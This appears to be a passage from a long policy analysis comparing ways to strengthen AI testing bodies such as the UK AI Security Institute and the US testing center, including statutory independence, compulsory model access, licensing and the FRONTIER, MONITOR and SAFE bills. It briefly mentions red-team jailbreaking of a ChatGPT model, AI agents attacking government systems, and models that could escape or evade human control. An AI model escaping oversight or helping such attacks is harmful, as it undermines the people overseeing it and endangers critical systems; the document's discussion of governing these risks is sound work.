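In June officials told the center to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government carried out the new executive order, according to a Wall Street Journal story cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The press reports troubled Senator Budd enough that his office wrote to two White House officials about them (Senator Budd's office, 2026). Under the bill the director "may" publish an evaluation. Because the decision would be the director's, officials would find it harder to defend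 an order not to publish. But the director would have no duty to publish, and one who can be dismissed at will might well obey such an order.

The bill also would not stop the White House from asking staff to report to it informally, as PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) said it recently had. The bill lets the director send assessments straight to the National Security Council and the White House science office, which could help if the commerce secretary tried to bury a finding, but not if the pressure came from the White House.

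The center played only a marginal part when the administration put export controls on Mythos and Fable, and when it delayed and then approved GPT-5.6. The bill would make a real difference in one respect, by entitling the director to a place in any White House process on AI policy that involves several agencies. Officials could still ignore what the director told them, but it would be harder to exclude the director from the process.

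### A statutory AISI and an assurance market

In September 2024, when the UK government was planning a law to make AISI an arm's-length body, the Tony Blair Institute, a British policy organisation, proposed making it more independent. Its paper *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024) recommended that Parliament establish AISI as a technical body with "operational freedom and limited political control". The paper compared AISI with NIST and Britain's National Physical Laboratory, which companies respect for their expertise, and argued that regulating would undermine that trusted position. Staff of Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta contributed to the paper but did not necessarily endorse all of it.

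The paper cited the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, an earlier government advisory body, as a warning. Ministers had meant the Centre to become independent, but it never did, and the paper judged that this made it less effective. The paper considered the National Data Guardian, who advises on the use of health data, a better model. The Guardian has statutory independence from the health department but no enforcement powers, which belong to the Information Commissioner. AISI has since moved further from independence, from a department to the centre of government.

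Unlike Obernolte, the Tony Blair Institute wanted binding duties on developers. AISI would monitor compliance and publish its findings, and existing regulators would enforce the duties. Until those regulators' responsibilities were clear, ministers could impose penalties based on AISI's evidence. This fills the gap in Obernolte's bill but weakens the argument from trust. A company has much the same reason to be guarded with AISI whether AISI issues a fine or supplies the evidence for it. Separating testing from enforcement may still help, because a tester with no say over penalties has less reason to look for a particular result.

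The paper also proposed that developers pay private firms to check most systems, with AISI writing the standards for those checks. Cavanaugh and Camilleri developed this idea further in November 2026, in response to AISI's loss of early access that autumn. They argued that the institute should become useful in ways that do not depend on the goodwill of a few American companies.

Their main suggestion is that AISI should play a central role in Britain's assurance market, meaning the firms that evaluate AI systems for a fee. Several national institutes and independent evaluators already use Inspect, AISI's free software for running tests, and sustained government support could make it the industry's standard. That would lower costs for new firms. AISI could also help set the requirements for checking AI in critical infrastructure, where the government may want a domestic firm to do the work,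 and the UK's accreditation service could certify the firms that meet them. The government estimated in 2025 that, with the right support, the domestic market could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030, though such forecasts deserve some caution.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri also want AISI to take on longer research projects with ARIA, the government's agency for ambitious research. One candidate is building infrastructure to identify AI agents and trace what they do. They accept that the assurance role would need a political decision to widen AISI's mandate, and they warn against overstretching its technical staff.

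This would give AISI a purpose if it lost early access again, though it would not replace that access. A certified firm can check how a bank uses a model already on sale, but it has no more right than AISI to see an unreleased one.

### Whether anyone has to listen

Critics of this option object that a better-funded institute would still have no power to act on its findings. Transformer points out that nobody in the federal government or at the frontier companies is legally required to listen to the center. The center's staff seem to have tested Anthropic's model days before the government took it offline, but their results apparently had little influence on the decision. Charlie Bullock, a senior research fellow at the Institute for Law and AI, expected the extra money in Obernolte's bill to let the center do its current work "maybe a little bit better, and a little bit more".

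Supporters can answer that developers often fix what testers report without being forced to, as OpenAI did in 2025. Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026) reports that Altman described the government's voluntary review of Astra as a "productive process" in September. Supporters can also point to the Mythos and Fable episode, in which the Commerce Department blocked those models under export law. The government therefore already had some power to stop a release, but it lacked a reliable way to bring the testers' evidence into the decision. A founding law could provide one without turning the testers into regulators.

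That answer works when the developer agrees with the finding or the president already wants to act, but not when the developer disagrees in good faith and the White House is undecided or distracted. Export controls are also poorly suited to this, because they are meant to control who abroad gets a technology, and a flaw in a model's safeguards is just as dangerous at home.

### The example release with a stronger tester

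If Congress passed Obernolte's bill and funded the center, the developer would still choose whether to submit its model and in what form. If it cooperated, the center could assign more people to the evaluation and compare the model's attacks with classified information about real ones. The finding on day 12 would then be more likely to be right, and harder for the developer to dismiss as unrealistic.

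The result goes to the developer, and the director can send it to the National Security Council the same day. The director may also publish the evaluation, but needs the developer's consent to include information the developer supplied. State regulators could not rely on that information to take action.

Extra staff would help most during the remaining 18 days. The center could help the developer find a repair, attack the repaired version and report again before release, perhaps more than once. If the developer is willing, this may be enough to resolve the case.

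If it isn't, the model goes on sale on day 30, unless the White House steps in under another law. In Britain, a statutory AISI could at least publish its finding without a minister's permission. If Parliament had also adopted the binding duties that the Tony Blair Institute wanted, a minister could fine the company for breaking them. But the institute conceded in its paper that fines have little effect on companies' behaviour and that Britain would struggle to block a release worldwide. Under Obernolte's bill, a developer could refuse access on day one without penalty, which would leave the enlarged center with nothing to test.

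## The case for giving the institute legal power to demand access

If a developer can refuse access without penalty, the direct remedy is to make refusal illegal. People who want this for AISI disagree about how far to go. Some would only require developers to hand over models and information, and would still let them decide when to release. Others would make AISI a regulator that licenses developers and can shut a model down.

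Both groups would build on AISI because the people who know how to test frontier models already work there. In an October speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) counted over a hundred technical experts at the institute. A new body would have to hire from the same small pool, probably taking many of its staff from AISI, and then build its own tests. AISI took about 18 months to get from one AI researcher in the science department to the joint test of o1, even with a prime minister pushing for it and no law to pass. Martin (2026) reports in *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn* that the cyber security bill now before Parliament has been in development for more than five years. A new body that needed its own act could easily start work several generations of models too late.

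In his speech, Narayan compared the present with the Industrial Revolution. He said Britain's early factory laws did little for child workers because the state could not enforce them, and in 1833 it appointed four inspectors for thousands of mills. He concluded that a law needs an expert institution behind it. An expert institution also needs legal power. The 1833 act let the inspectors enter a working mill without the owner's consent, while AISI has the experts but no such right.

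### A duty to hand over models, or a licence to train them

Compulsory access alone would change little about how a test works, but AISI would decide which version of a model it needed and when, and a company that refused would face a fine. A duty to supply the final version early enough to test it properly would have addressed the complaints MPs made in July about interim results and unverified safeguards.

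Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, wanted to go further. UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments* (2026) to the cyber bill refers to his proposed new clause on "standards, inspection and enforcement powers" for AISI.

ControlAI, a campaign group that wants governments to prevent superintelligence, has the most ambitious plan. ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* would make AISI an independent regulator that issues three kinds of licence:

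- A training licence, for any model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps by which developers measure training. Applicants would submit detailed plans for reducing risk, including how they would shut a dangerous system down.
- A compute licence, for cloud companies and data centres that can run more than 10^17 operations per second. They would have to track their hardware and check who their customers are.
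- An application licence, for companies that build on a licensed model. Approval would be automatic unless the new product was significantly more capable.

The compute threshold for licensing data centres is low. A data centre running at that speed would take just over three years (10^8 seconds) to reach the training threshold, and about a hundred Nvidia H100 chips can theoretically run that fast. The regulator would therefore have to license many sites that are too slow to train a frontier model alone in practice. ControlAI can reply that a developer might otherwise split a large training run between several small sites.

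The regulator would also enforce bans on building systems that surpass human intelligence in general tasks, escape the environment set for them, or improve other AI systems. The last ban would outlaw current practice. AISI told the prime minister in November that companies already use AI to build their next models. An AI Security Board would set the thresholds and could order the shutdown of a model or an application.

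One large advantage of a training licence over a duty to hand over finished models is that the regulator would have a say before the model existed, and so before any internal deployment. But few companies train frontier models in Britain, so a British licence would mostly regulate training that happens elsewhere.

Another problem with the plan is that ControlAI wanted the regulator to sit under DSIT, which no longer exists. The Cabinet Office is too close to the prime minister to be a natural place for an independent regulator.

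### Labour's promise and the October package

Labour won the 2024 election promising binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. According to ControlAI, Peter Kyle said the party would work to make the companies' voluntary safety commitments mandatory, and the government later promised to turn AISI from an advisory body into a statutory one. Under Keir Starmer, ministers planned a short bill that would have required developers to give AISI their largest models for testing. They delayed it in 2025, partly to align with the Trump administration and partly because they feared driving AI companies away. Starmer had left office by late July 2026, and the bill never reached Parliament.

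Andy Burnham succeeded him as the risks were becoming harder to dismiss. Agents built by American companies had attacked government systems in Australia, the United States and Canada. *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026) reports that by early September ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious national security risks.

Narayan still sounded reluctant. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reported that he told Labour's autumn conference he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He argued that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, because copyright law made it illegal to train a frontier language model there and the country lacked the energy and data centres to build one. John Buyers, a lawyer at CMS, thought this overstated the law. A developer that trains on unlicensed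 material risks a civil suit from the owners, but the law does not forbid the training itself. Even if Narayan were right, his argument would cover only models trained in Britain, and the models that worry ministers come from abroad.

On 12 October his tone changed. "We will legislate wherever necessary", he said in the speech in which he recalled the factory inspectors. But most of the package he announced concerned defence. Ministers would extend two pilots in which frontier models had helped find and fix over a thousand weaknesses in government systems. AISI and the NCSC would work out how to respond to an incident involving AI agents. The Cabinet Office warned that such an incident could spread faster and wider than the emergencies governments usually plan for.

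The legal part was tentative. Ministers would consider rules on incident reporting and look at how to protect hospitals and utilities from AI systems that evade human oversight.

Carla Baker of the security company Palo Alto Networks said a reporting rule would depend on which organisations it covered and how it defined "frontier" and "incident". She also said companies were reporting breaches by AI agents months after they happened (Muncaster, 2026, *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*). A duty to report helps only if the company has noticed the incident.

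### The new clause in the cyber bill

A week later the government put forward a stronger measure, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which toughens the rules for essential services such as health, energy and water, and extends them to data centres and managed IT providers. Members of both Houses had been trying for months to write AI into the bill, although its drafters were not thinking mainly about frontier AI.

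Baroness Kidron and Lord Clement-Jones proposed an amendment to the UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* that would add AI products to the digital services it covers. They wanted to find out whether ministers thought the bill already included these products. In the Commons, Sobel proposed emergency powers for ministers in *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (2026). Ministers could not have used these powers before a release, because they would apply only once an AI system running in a data centre had helped to compromise an important network. Another proposal would have required regulated AI services to prove that they could neither carry out nor support attacks on critical infrastructure, according to MLex's *Tech suppliers tied to ‘hostile states’ face UK block* (2026).

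The government tabled its own clause on 19 October. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* described it as a way for the government to understand how AI cyber incidents occur and prevent them from recurring. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, interpreted it much more broadly. She wrote that the government could inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems and require them to run their own tests, and that ministers could sanction any that refused.

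Both accounts could be true, because a power that ministers want for investigating incidents can be broad enough for other uses. If ministers used the clause only after something had gone wrong, AISI would gain no new access to models before their release. Using it as broadly as Smith expects would give Britain compulsory access for the first time.

The powers would belong to the government, so this is not quite what AISI's supporters asked for. Ministers would probably rely on AISI to do the testing, since it has the staff, but AISI could not demand access to a model if ministers chose not to. They might well choose not to during trade talks with Washington.

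The clause would reach developers through their customers. If an energy company or a data centre uses an AI model, Smith wrote, both the model and its developer could come within the bill as a critical supplier. This suits pre-release testing poorly, because an unreleased model has no customers. Ministers might argue that a developer's earlier models already make it a critical supplier, so they can ask about its next one, but the developer's lawyers would dispute that.

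Much will depend on secondary legislation, the detailed rules that ministers make under an act. The government plans to consult industry on these rules. The bill is nearly finished. The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and the Lords are due to examine the Commons' changes on 7 December, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). Both Houses must agree on the same text before the bill can become law. The government's own clause will probably survive because the government has a majority in the Commons.

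### What Burnham's four principles would require

On 30 November Burnham told a committee of senior MPs that humans must always keep control of AI, and set out four principles as the start of a conversation about global rules. He hopes to turn them into an international agreement, which he calls the Manchester Compact, during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists them:

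1. AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
2. Developers are open about the risks they know of and quick to report incidents.
3. Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
4. AI is a force for good, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Independent checking most clearly needs a law. In *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, a transcript published by Byrne (2026), Burnham suggested that the experts might work inside the AI companies. Without a legal right to be there, a company could ask them to leave. Openness needs a law too, at least for the things a company would rather not disclose. Liam Byrne, whose committee had published a report on AI safety two weeks earlier, told Burnham that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. A duty to hand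 over models and information would cover most of what these two principles require.

Control is harder because it is partly an engineering goal, and no act of Parliament can make a model controllable. But if stepping in means halting a model when its developer won't, the government needs the power to do so, which goes well beyond a power to demand access. Ministers can fund AI for science and medicine without a new law. Keeping the strongest models away from bad actors would probably require limits on who may release or obtain them. These limits would burden open-weight models most, because their developers cannot choose who downloads them.

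Burnham did not propose a law for any of the four. He promised to pass the cyber bill, asked the companies to be transparent, and offered AISI's help with independent evaluation. Companies may cooperate with him more than they did with earlier ministers. He had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind that weekend, and he told the MPs that some in the industry now thought intervention was needed. But a company that wants rules for the whole industry could still object if Britain demanded access to its next model.

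### If an American developer refuses

Almost every closed model that AISI tests comes from an American company. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but its parent company is American. Parliament can pass a law that covers these companies, but enforcing it would be harder.

Britain has some leverage over OpenAI and Anthropic. Both have offices in London and customers across the country, so a fine or a ban on sales would cost them money. A legal duty to give AISI access might also work without any penalty, because companies could cite it to their own government. When the White House asked developers in September to keep new models from AISI, they had no legal reason to refuse. Under such a duty, they could have replied that British law required them to provide access.

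The White House could then have replaced its request with an order. It had already used export law to block Anthropic's Mythos and Fable, and a similar order could make it illegal to send AISI a model that British law required the company to share. A company caught between the two governments would almost certainly obey Washington. Compulsory access therefore protects AISI much better against an uncooperative company than against an uncooperative American government.

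Ministers can also act on British customers instead of the foreign developer. In August the government proposed "vendor-related directions" in a list of amendments published by UK Parliament. A minister could order a provider of essential services to restrict, disable or never install a supplier's product if its use might threaten national security, wherever the supplier is. Such an order is much easier to enforce because the hospital or power company that receives it is in Britain.

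The proposed power would be little use against a model that helps criminals, however, because it applies to a risk that arises from the provider's own use of the product. A hospital that uses the model to summarise patient notes isn't the source of the danger, and taking the model away from the hospital doesn't stop an attacker from using it.

Refusal also harms Britain. Smith points out that the country has no general-purpose frontier developer and depends on American and Chinese models. In October someone used OpenAI's tools to find a flaw in PHP, a programming language that by one estimate runs on 70% of websites. If developers respond to British demands by withholding models from Britain, its defenders lose tools like these, which attackers abroad can still use.

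Smith supports this worry with research from the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU, compared with the US. The figures show that companies treat markets differently, but they are weaker evidence about the effect of compulsory access, since Britain reached 7% without any such law. The four-percentage-point gap between Britain and the EU, which has its own AI law, may be a better guide to what legislation adds, though it could also have other causes.

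### Too much discretion, or too little power

Smith's other complaint is about democratic scrutiny. The government introduced the clause at the last stage for substantial amendments, and she expected a single day of debate to be the only real chance to examine it, which is very little for a power to inspect companies anywhere in the world.

Peers had raised similar worries about the rest of the bill. The Lords committee that examines ministers' law-making powers objected to provisions that would let ministers change parts of the act by regulation. The Constitution Committee wanted companies to have a right of appeal on the merits against penalties under the bill's national security powers, not just a review of whether ministers had followed the law. Lord Clement-Jones proposed amendments on both points, and another that would have required eight weeks of public consultation before most new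 rules.

Defenders of broad powers can reply that exact definitions quickly become outdated. ControlAI's training threshold is 10^25 operations, which was near the frontier in 2023 and is nowhere near it now. Ministers who had to return to Parliament for each update would always be late. Defenders can also point to safeguards elsewhere in the bill. Under the government's text for vendor-related directions, a minister must consider an order necessary and proportionate, consult the supplier where practicable, publish a notice and report to Parliament each year. National security exceptions weaken several of these safeguards, but the safeguards would still be a reasonable model for powers over developers.

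Others think the bill is too weak. In November, a Lords committee on national resilience said the bill fell short and urged ministers to make sure regulators had the resources to enforce it, Martin reported. Richard Wainwright of the software company Okta wanted ministers to consider a kill switch for AI agents.

The objection about discretion is strongest against the October clause, which would leave many choices to ministers. It is much weaker against a narrow duty to give AISI access to any model above a stated level of capability, with a fixed deadline and a right of appeal. Parliament could write that duty in a page or two, and it would make it harder for ministers to abuse the power or avoid using it.

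### The example release with compulsory access

Suppose Parliament has passed the narrow duty. On day one AISI orders the developer to supply a version of the model without safeguards, documents describing how the safeguards work, and time with the engineers who built them. If the developer complies, the test goes much as it would under a good voluntary agreement, except that the developer can't end it early. AISI reports its finding to the developer and ministers on day 12. The developer disagrees, and it can still release the model on day 30, because the duty lets AISI examine a model but not block its release.

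If the developer refuses on day one, AISI can begin the process of fining it, but that process is slow. Under the appeal that Lord Clement-Jones proposed for the bill's national security powers, a company would have 28 days to bring its case, and the fine would be suspended until the case ended. With a similar rule here, the model would be on sale long before the developer paid anything. A daily fine from the first refusal, or a ban on British sales until AISI had received the model, would pressure the developer while there was still time to test.

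Under ControlAI's draft *UK ASI Security Bill*, the regulator would be involved much earlier, because the developer would have needed a licence before training the model. The bill lists the ability to break into computer networks independently among the skills that suggest a system is approaching superintelligence, so this model would have attracted attention well before day one. After the finding on day 12, the board could order the developer not to offer the model in Britain until it had repaired the safeguards. A developer that valued its British customers might use the remaining 18 days to make the repairs.

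It might also leave Britain out of the launch. The model would then go on sale in the United States on day 30, and an attacker with an American account could use it against a British company's network the same day.

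## The case for a new regulator, with the institute as its technical adviser

ControlAI wants AISI to test a model and then decide whether anyone may use it. Other reformers would leave testing to AISI or the US center and have a new regulator use the results to decide what the developer may do.

### Measuring a risk and accepting it

In the example release, the testers and the developer disagree about how easily a hostile user could get past the safeguards, which testers can measure at least roughly. They also disagree about whether a model with such safeguards should go on sale, and no test can settle that. A model that can break into a company's network can also help the company find its own weak points first, so delaying it protects some people and leaves others exposed for longer. Somebody has to weigh one group's interests against the other's, and knowing how to jailbreak a model doesn't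 especially qualify anyone to do that. Supporters of a regulator want elected politicians, or a public body working under rules they have set, to make the choice.

Testing a model and deciding whether to release it also call for different habits. The o1 testers told readers not to treat their scores as a verdict on release. That was right for researchers, but a regulator has to decide by day 30 whether the model can go on sale. If the developer has a fair complaint about the test, a tester that also makes the final decision has to judge its own methods. American car regulation has this problem, and supporters of a separate regulator would rather avoid it.

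Washington has already used export law to stop models, Mythos and Fable, without a regulator. But export law doesn't set out how safe a model has to be, so developers can't know beforehand what would satisfy officials, and outsiders can't tell whether officials treat two companies alike. A regulator with published rules, a deadline and a right of appeal would have more power over developers, but it would also be more predictable for them.

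### Ten gaps in the British system

In November, Liam Byrne's Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee set out much of the British case in *Guardrails for growth* (2026). Its MPs, from three parties, called AISI's work invaluable and wanted to protect its access and its talent. They also warned that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee early access to models, disclosure of incidents, or any action "when public and company safety assessments differ", as they do in the example release. The committee concluded that decisions about which risks society should accept "must ultimately rest with Government, accountable to Parliament". Researchers would inform those decisions.

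Five weeks earlier, former OpenAI and Anthropic employees had told the members about the safety concerns that led them to leave, according to the committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). In the same sitting, the members put that evidence to OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, and then questioned AISI and senior officials.

The committee found ten gaps in the UK's arrangements. Two bear directly on AISI's present work: Britain has no statutory powers of access to models, and it lacks independent verification of developers' safety claims. Another two, weak liability rules and poor protection for whistleblowers, are mostly matters for Parliament and the courts. The other six need somebody who can make rules and apply them:

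- no definition of the harms and levels of risk that the country will accept
- too few controls on training, containment and internal deployment
- no requirement for safety evidence before release
- no mandatory incident reporting
- no power to restrict or halt deployment
- too few safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse

The lack of compulsory access to models and the lack of power to halt them appear as separate gaps, so giving AISI compulsory access would close only the first.

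Risk levels probably have to be agreed first. AISI's red team needed about six hours to get hacking tips from a ChatGPT model. Nobody has decided whether six hours is too few, so a regulator with the power to stop a model would have no standard for judging such a result. AISI could propose a figure and explain what it would mean in practice, but on the committee's reasoning, the government should choose it.

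Release is irreversible mainly for open-weight models. A regulator can order a company to switch off a model that runs on its own computers, but it can't recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. It therefore has to decide whether to stop an open-weight model before release. The four days' warning about Kimi K3 would have been just enough time for an emergency order if British law allowed one and Moonshot had a reason to obey it. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee acknowledged that most leading models come from firms outside the UK's jurisdiction.

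The committee's summary gives the final decision to "Government", which could mean either a minister or an independent regulator. A minister can act within hours and must answer for the decision in the Commons, but is exposed to pressure from the White House during trade talks. An independent regulator would find it easier to delay an American model when doing so was diplomatically awkward, but would be less directly accountable to the voters whose authority is supposed to justify the decision.

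The committee did not think a regulator would be enough by itself. It suggested that Britain might need five approaches at once: targeted rules for known risks, a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, a set of digital rights, criminal penalties for misusing models, and an international convention. Under a duty to prevent harm, unlike an approval system, the developer would decide for itself what was safe enough and would answer for that decision if it turned out badly. That is quicker, but it suits harms that a court can put right afterwards much better than it suits an attack on a hospital.

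The committee aimed its case partly at ministers who worry about growth. It argued that businesses and the public won't adopt AI they don't trust, and cited OECD estimates that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to British labour productivity growth over the next decade. Because those estimates are for the effect of AI rather than regulation, they support the committee's argument only if distrust is what holds adoption back, and cost or lack of skills may matter more.

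### The human rights committee's regulator

Two months before Byrne's committee reported, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) had called outright for a new regulator and a dedicated AI bill. The joint committee, made up of 12 MPs and peers, began its inquiry in July 2025 and received more than 70 written submissions.

The committee's reasons mainly concerned the way organisations use AI on people, and had little to do with hackers. Members had heard about software that flags workers for discipline without reasonable cause, profiles prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect Black and minority ethnic people, and scans faces in public places without consent. People often don't know that AI played a part in what happened to them, which makes it hard to complain. The committee also objected that large developers can pass legal liability on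 to the organisations that use their systems, even when the developer is better placed to prevent the harm.

The new regulator would be a single, independent statutory body. *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* (Woollacott, 2026) describes a regulator that would hear concerns about AI, oversee AI companies, monitor harms, set codes of practice and impose sanctions. *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026) reports that it could also pull systems off the market. The human rights committee pointed out that no British regulator can currently test a system before its release or hold back one that poses unacceptable risks.

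The bill Rijo describes would sort systems by risk, with light duties for a shopping assistant, for example, and much heavier ones for systems "posing a high risk of causing harm to human rights". These high-risk systems would need approval before anyone could supply or use them. Everyone in the supply chain, from the original developer to the final user, would have to look for risks and deal with them, in proportion to their role. The committee thought the EU's AI Act might be a useful starting point for these duties. Parliament would put broad principles in the legislation and leave the details to codes of practice, which are quicker to change.

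The bill would also ban some uses, such as subliminal techniques and software that infers people's emotions. The committee wanted the ban to cover artificial general intelligence and superintelligence where they risk very serious and widespread harm, including through a "capacity to evade effective human control".

A regulator could hardly apply that ban without an adviser like AISI. A product description usually shows whether a company's software infers emotions, but whether a model could evade human control is a research question, which AISI has worked on since 2023. The regulator's lawyers would need AISI to tell them which models show signs of this ability, how strong the evidence is, and whether the developer's objections have merit.

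The main weakness of this plan is its breadth. One body would deal with benefits decisions, workplace monitoring, police cameras and frontier models. Most complaints would be about the first three, because AI already affects identifiable people in those areas, and regulators tend to hire staff to handle the complaints they receive. A separate division for frontier models, with AISI's help written into the law, would reduce the problem. Another option is a much smaller regulator for frontier developers only, which would more closely fit the gaps that Byrne's committee described.

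The committee noted that the bill ministers promised in 2024 had still not appeared. In September 2026 Narayan wrote to Byrne that the government was "keeping the full range of potential interventions under consideration", which leaves a regulator possible without committing the government to one.

### The FRONTIER Act of July 2026

American reformers first tried to expand the US center's role rather than create a separate body. Obernolte and Trahan's draft Great American AI Act, circulated in June, would have established the center in law within the Commerce Department, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section-by-Section*. The Institute for Law & AI explains that the draft would also have moved the center out of NIST and given it a "quasi-regulatory" role administering new transparency and auditing rules.

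In July the two representatives introduced a separate bill on frontier models, the FRONTIER Act, which gave that role to a new under secretary of commerce for AI security. In the version described in the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the under secretary would write the rules, register developers, receive incident reports and license outside auditors. The summary gives the US center no part in this. The under secretary could presumably ask the center for help, since both would be in the same department, but the bill does not assign the new regulator a technical adviser.

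A developer's duties would depend on its size. Any company that had trained a model with more than 10^26 operations would have to publish a report on the model's capabilities and risks by its release. A company that also had revenue above $50 million and had spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years would need a published safety framework and a yearly audit. A company with more than $10 billion in spending and $5 billion in revenue would have to keep an outside auditor who could see its unredacted records at any time.

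That auditor would have to exercise a lot of judgement. Under the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a company has dealt with catastrophic risk acceptably if a model's expected benefits outweigh the remaining risk, given the likelihood and size of both. Red teamers can estimate how often a safeguard fails, but they have no particular way of estimating a new model's benefits to medicine or business, let alone of deciding how many deaths those benefits would justify. Congress would set the test, but a private firm would apply it first, which is hard to reconcile with the argument that such choices need democratic authority.

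The commerce secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or destroys more than $1 billion of property. The incident must also happen in one of a few ways, such as the model helping to make a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control.

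A provisional order would last up to 45 days and could rest on a preliminary judgement. A final order would last 90 days and need written findings, with new ones for each renewal. The developer could demand a fast hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then challenge it in court. A developer that broke an order could face a penalty of up to $10 million a day.

The bill would also make such orders the only way for any part of the federal government to restrict a frontier model on these grounds. That would protect companies from the kind of improvised intervention Anthropic experienced, but it could leave the government with fewer options if the secretary hesitated.

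Three Republicans and three Democrats sponsored the bill, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), but some supporters of regulation still criticised it. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Americans for Responsible Innovation objected that the bill would override state safeguards and gave whistleblowers no way to report violations. The bill would have stopped states from imposing new duties on developers in the areas it covered, and its drafters had the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois in mind.

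### Anthropic's draft and the Senate's

Congress was still considering similar ideas in September. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that senators were negotiating a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws.

In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Like the FRONTIER Act, the bill would require outside evaluators to assess developers for catastrophic risk, but it would let the evaluators certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI expected evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits, according to *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026).

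Anthropic's draft would also make it harder to block a model. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to issue the order, and the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. The judge would have to consider how the order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode noted that the draft does not require the judge to consider the harm the public might suffer if the model stayed on sale.

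A company that the government has already shut out of the market once has good reason to want a judge involved, and the July FRONTIER Act also gives developers a hearing and a court, though after the government's order instead of before it. That timing matters when a flaw in a model's safeguards could help attackers within hours. A developer wrongly ordered off the market loses some weeks of sales, but waiting for a slow court when the government is right harms other people, and it may be impossible to compensate them.

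Hashim credits the draft with better provisions on company security than FRONTIER's, and with ways to handle containment failures and automated AI research. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the language on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it.

### Three bills in December

By early December, American proposals had become tougher. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three of them. Each would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

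Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the mildest of the three. It keeps the outside auditors and the power to block, and contains no binding federal safety standards. The biggest change from the July version is that states could now set stricter rules than the federal government. Obernolte, who led the July version, is not formally a sponsor of the new one, seemingly because of this change, although the timing may be a coincidence. Trahan says they are still talking.

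Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on 3 December according to a release carried by Targeted News Service, would bring in full licensing, under which developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues describe this as a formal version of what the Trump administration already does, and the delay and later approval of GPT-5.6 fit that description. Unlike the current practice, a licensing law would have to specify who decides and on what basis.

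The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from the Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and the Republican Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal deployment as well as before release. Burnham raised a similar idea in London. Schiff did too in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), where he called independent monitors inside the companies one of the most promising suggestions. But his own bill relies on independent verification organisations, and only SAFE would have the government do the testing.

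The SAFE draft would require models to meet government safety standards and make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. It would also let the government limit how fast a company's AI capabilities grow, or the resources used to develop them, and require companies to "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect allow a ban on fully automated AI research. They name the US center as the body that would set these limits. If the center did set them, SAFE would make it a regulator, or part of one, and end the separation between adviser and decision-maker that this option depends on.

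| Proposal | Who assesses the model or company | Main condition on the developer | Power to stop | Stronger state laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER, July | Outside auditors licensed by the government | Safety framework and public reports | Commerce secretary, for 45 or 90 days at a time | Overridden |
| FRONTIER, revised | Independent verification organisations | Evaluation; no binding federal safety standards | Government can block dangerous models | Kept |
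| MONITOR | Independent verification organisations | Approval before release | Government can refuse approval | Kept |
| SAFE AI draft | Government evaluators inside companies | Government safety standards | Commerce secretary | Kept |
| Anthropic's draft | Outside evaluators that certify themselves | Outside assessment for catastrophic risk | Commerce Department, if a federal court agrees | Overridden |

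SAFE is the only one of the three December bills with sponsors from both parties, and only one of its sponsors is a Republican. Democrats take control of Congress in January, so all three bills are probably best read as drafts for the next session. A bill would still need the signature of a president whose administration has told the US center to guard against burdensome regulation abroad.

### Delay, duplication and weak rules

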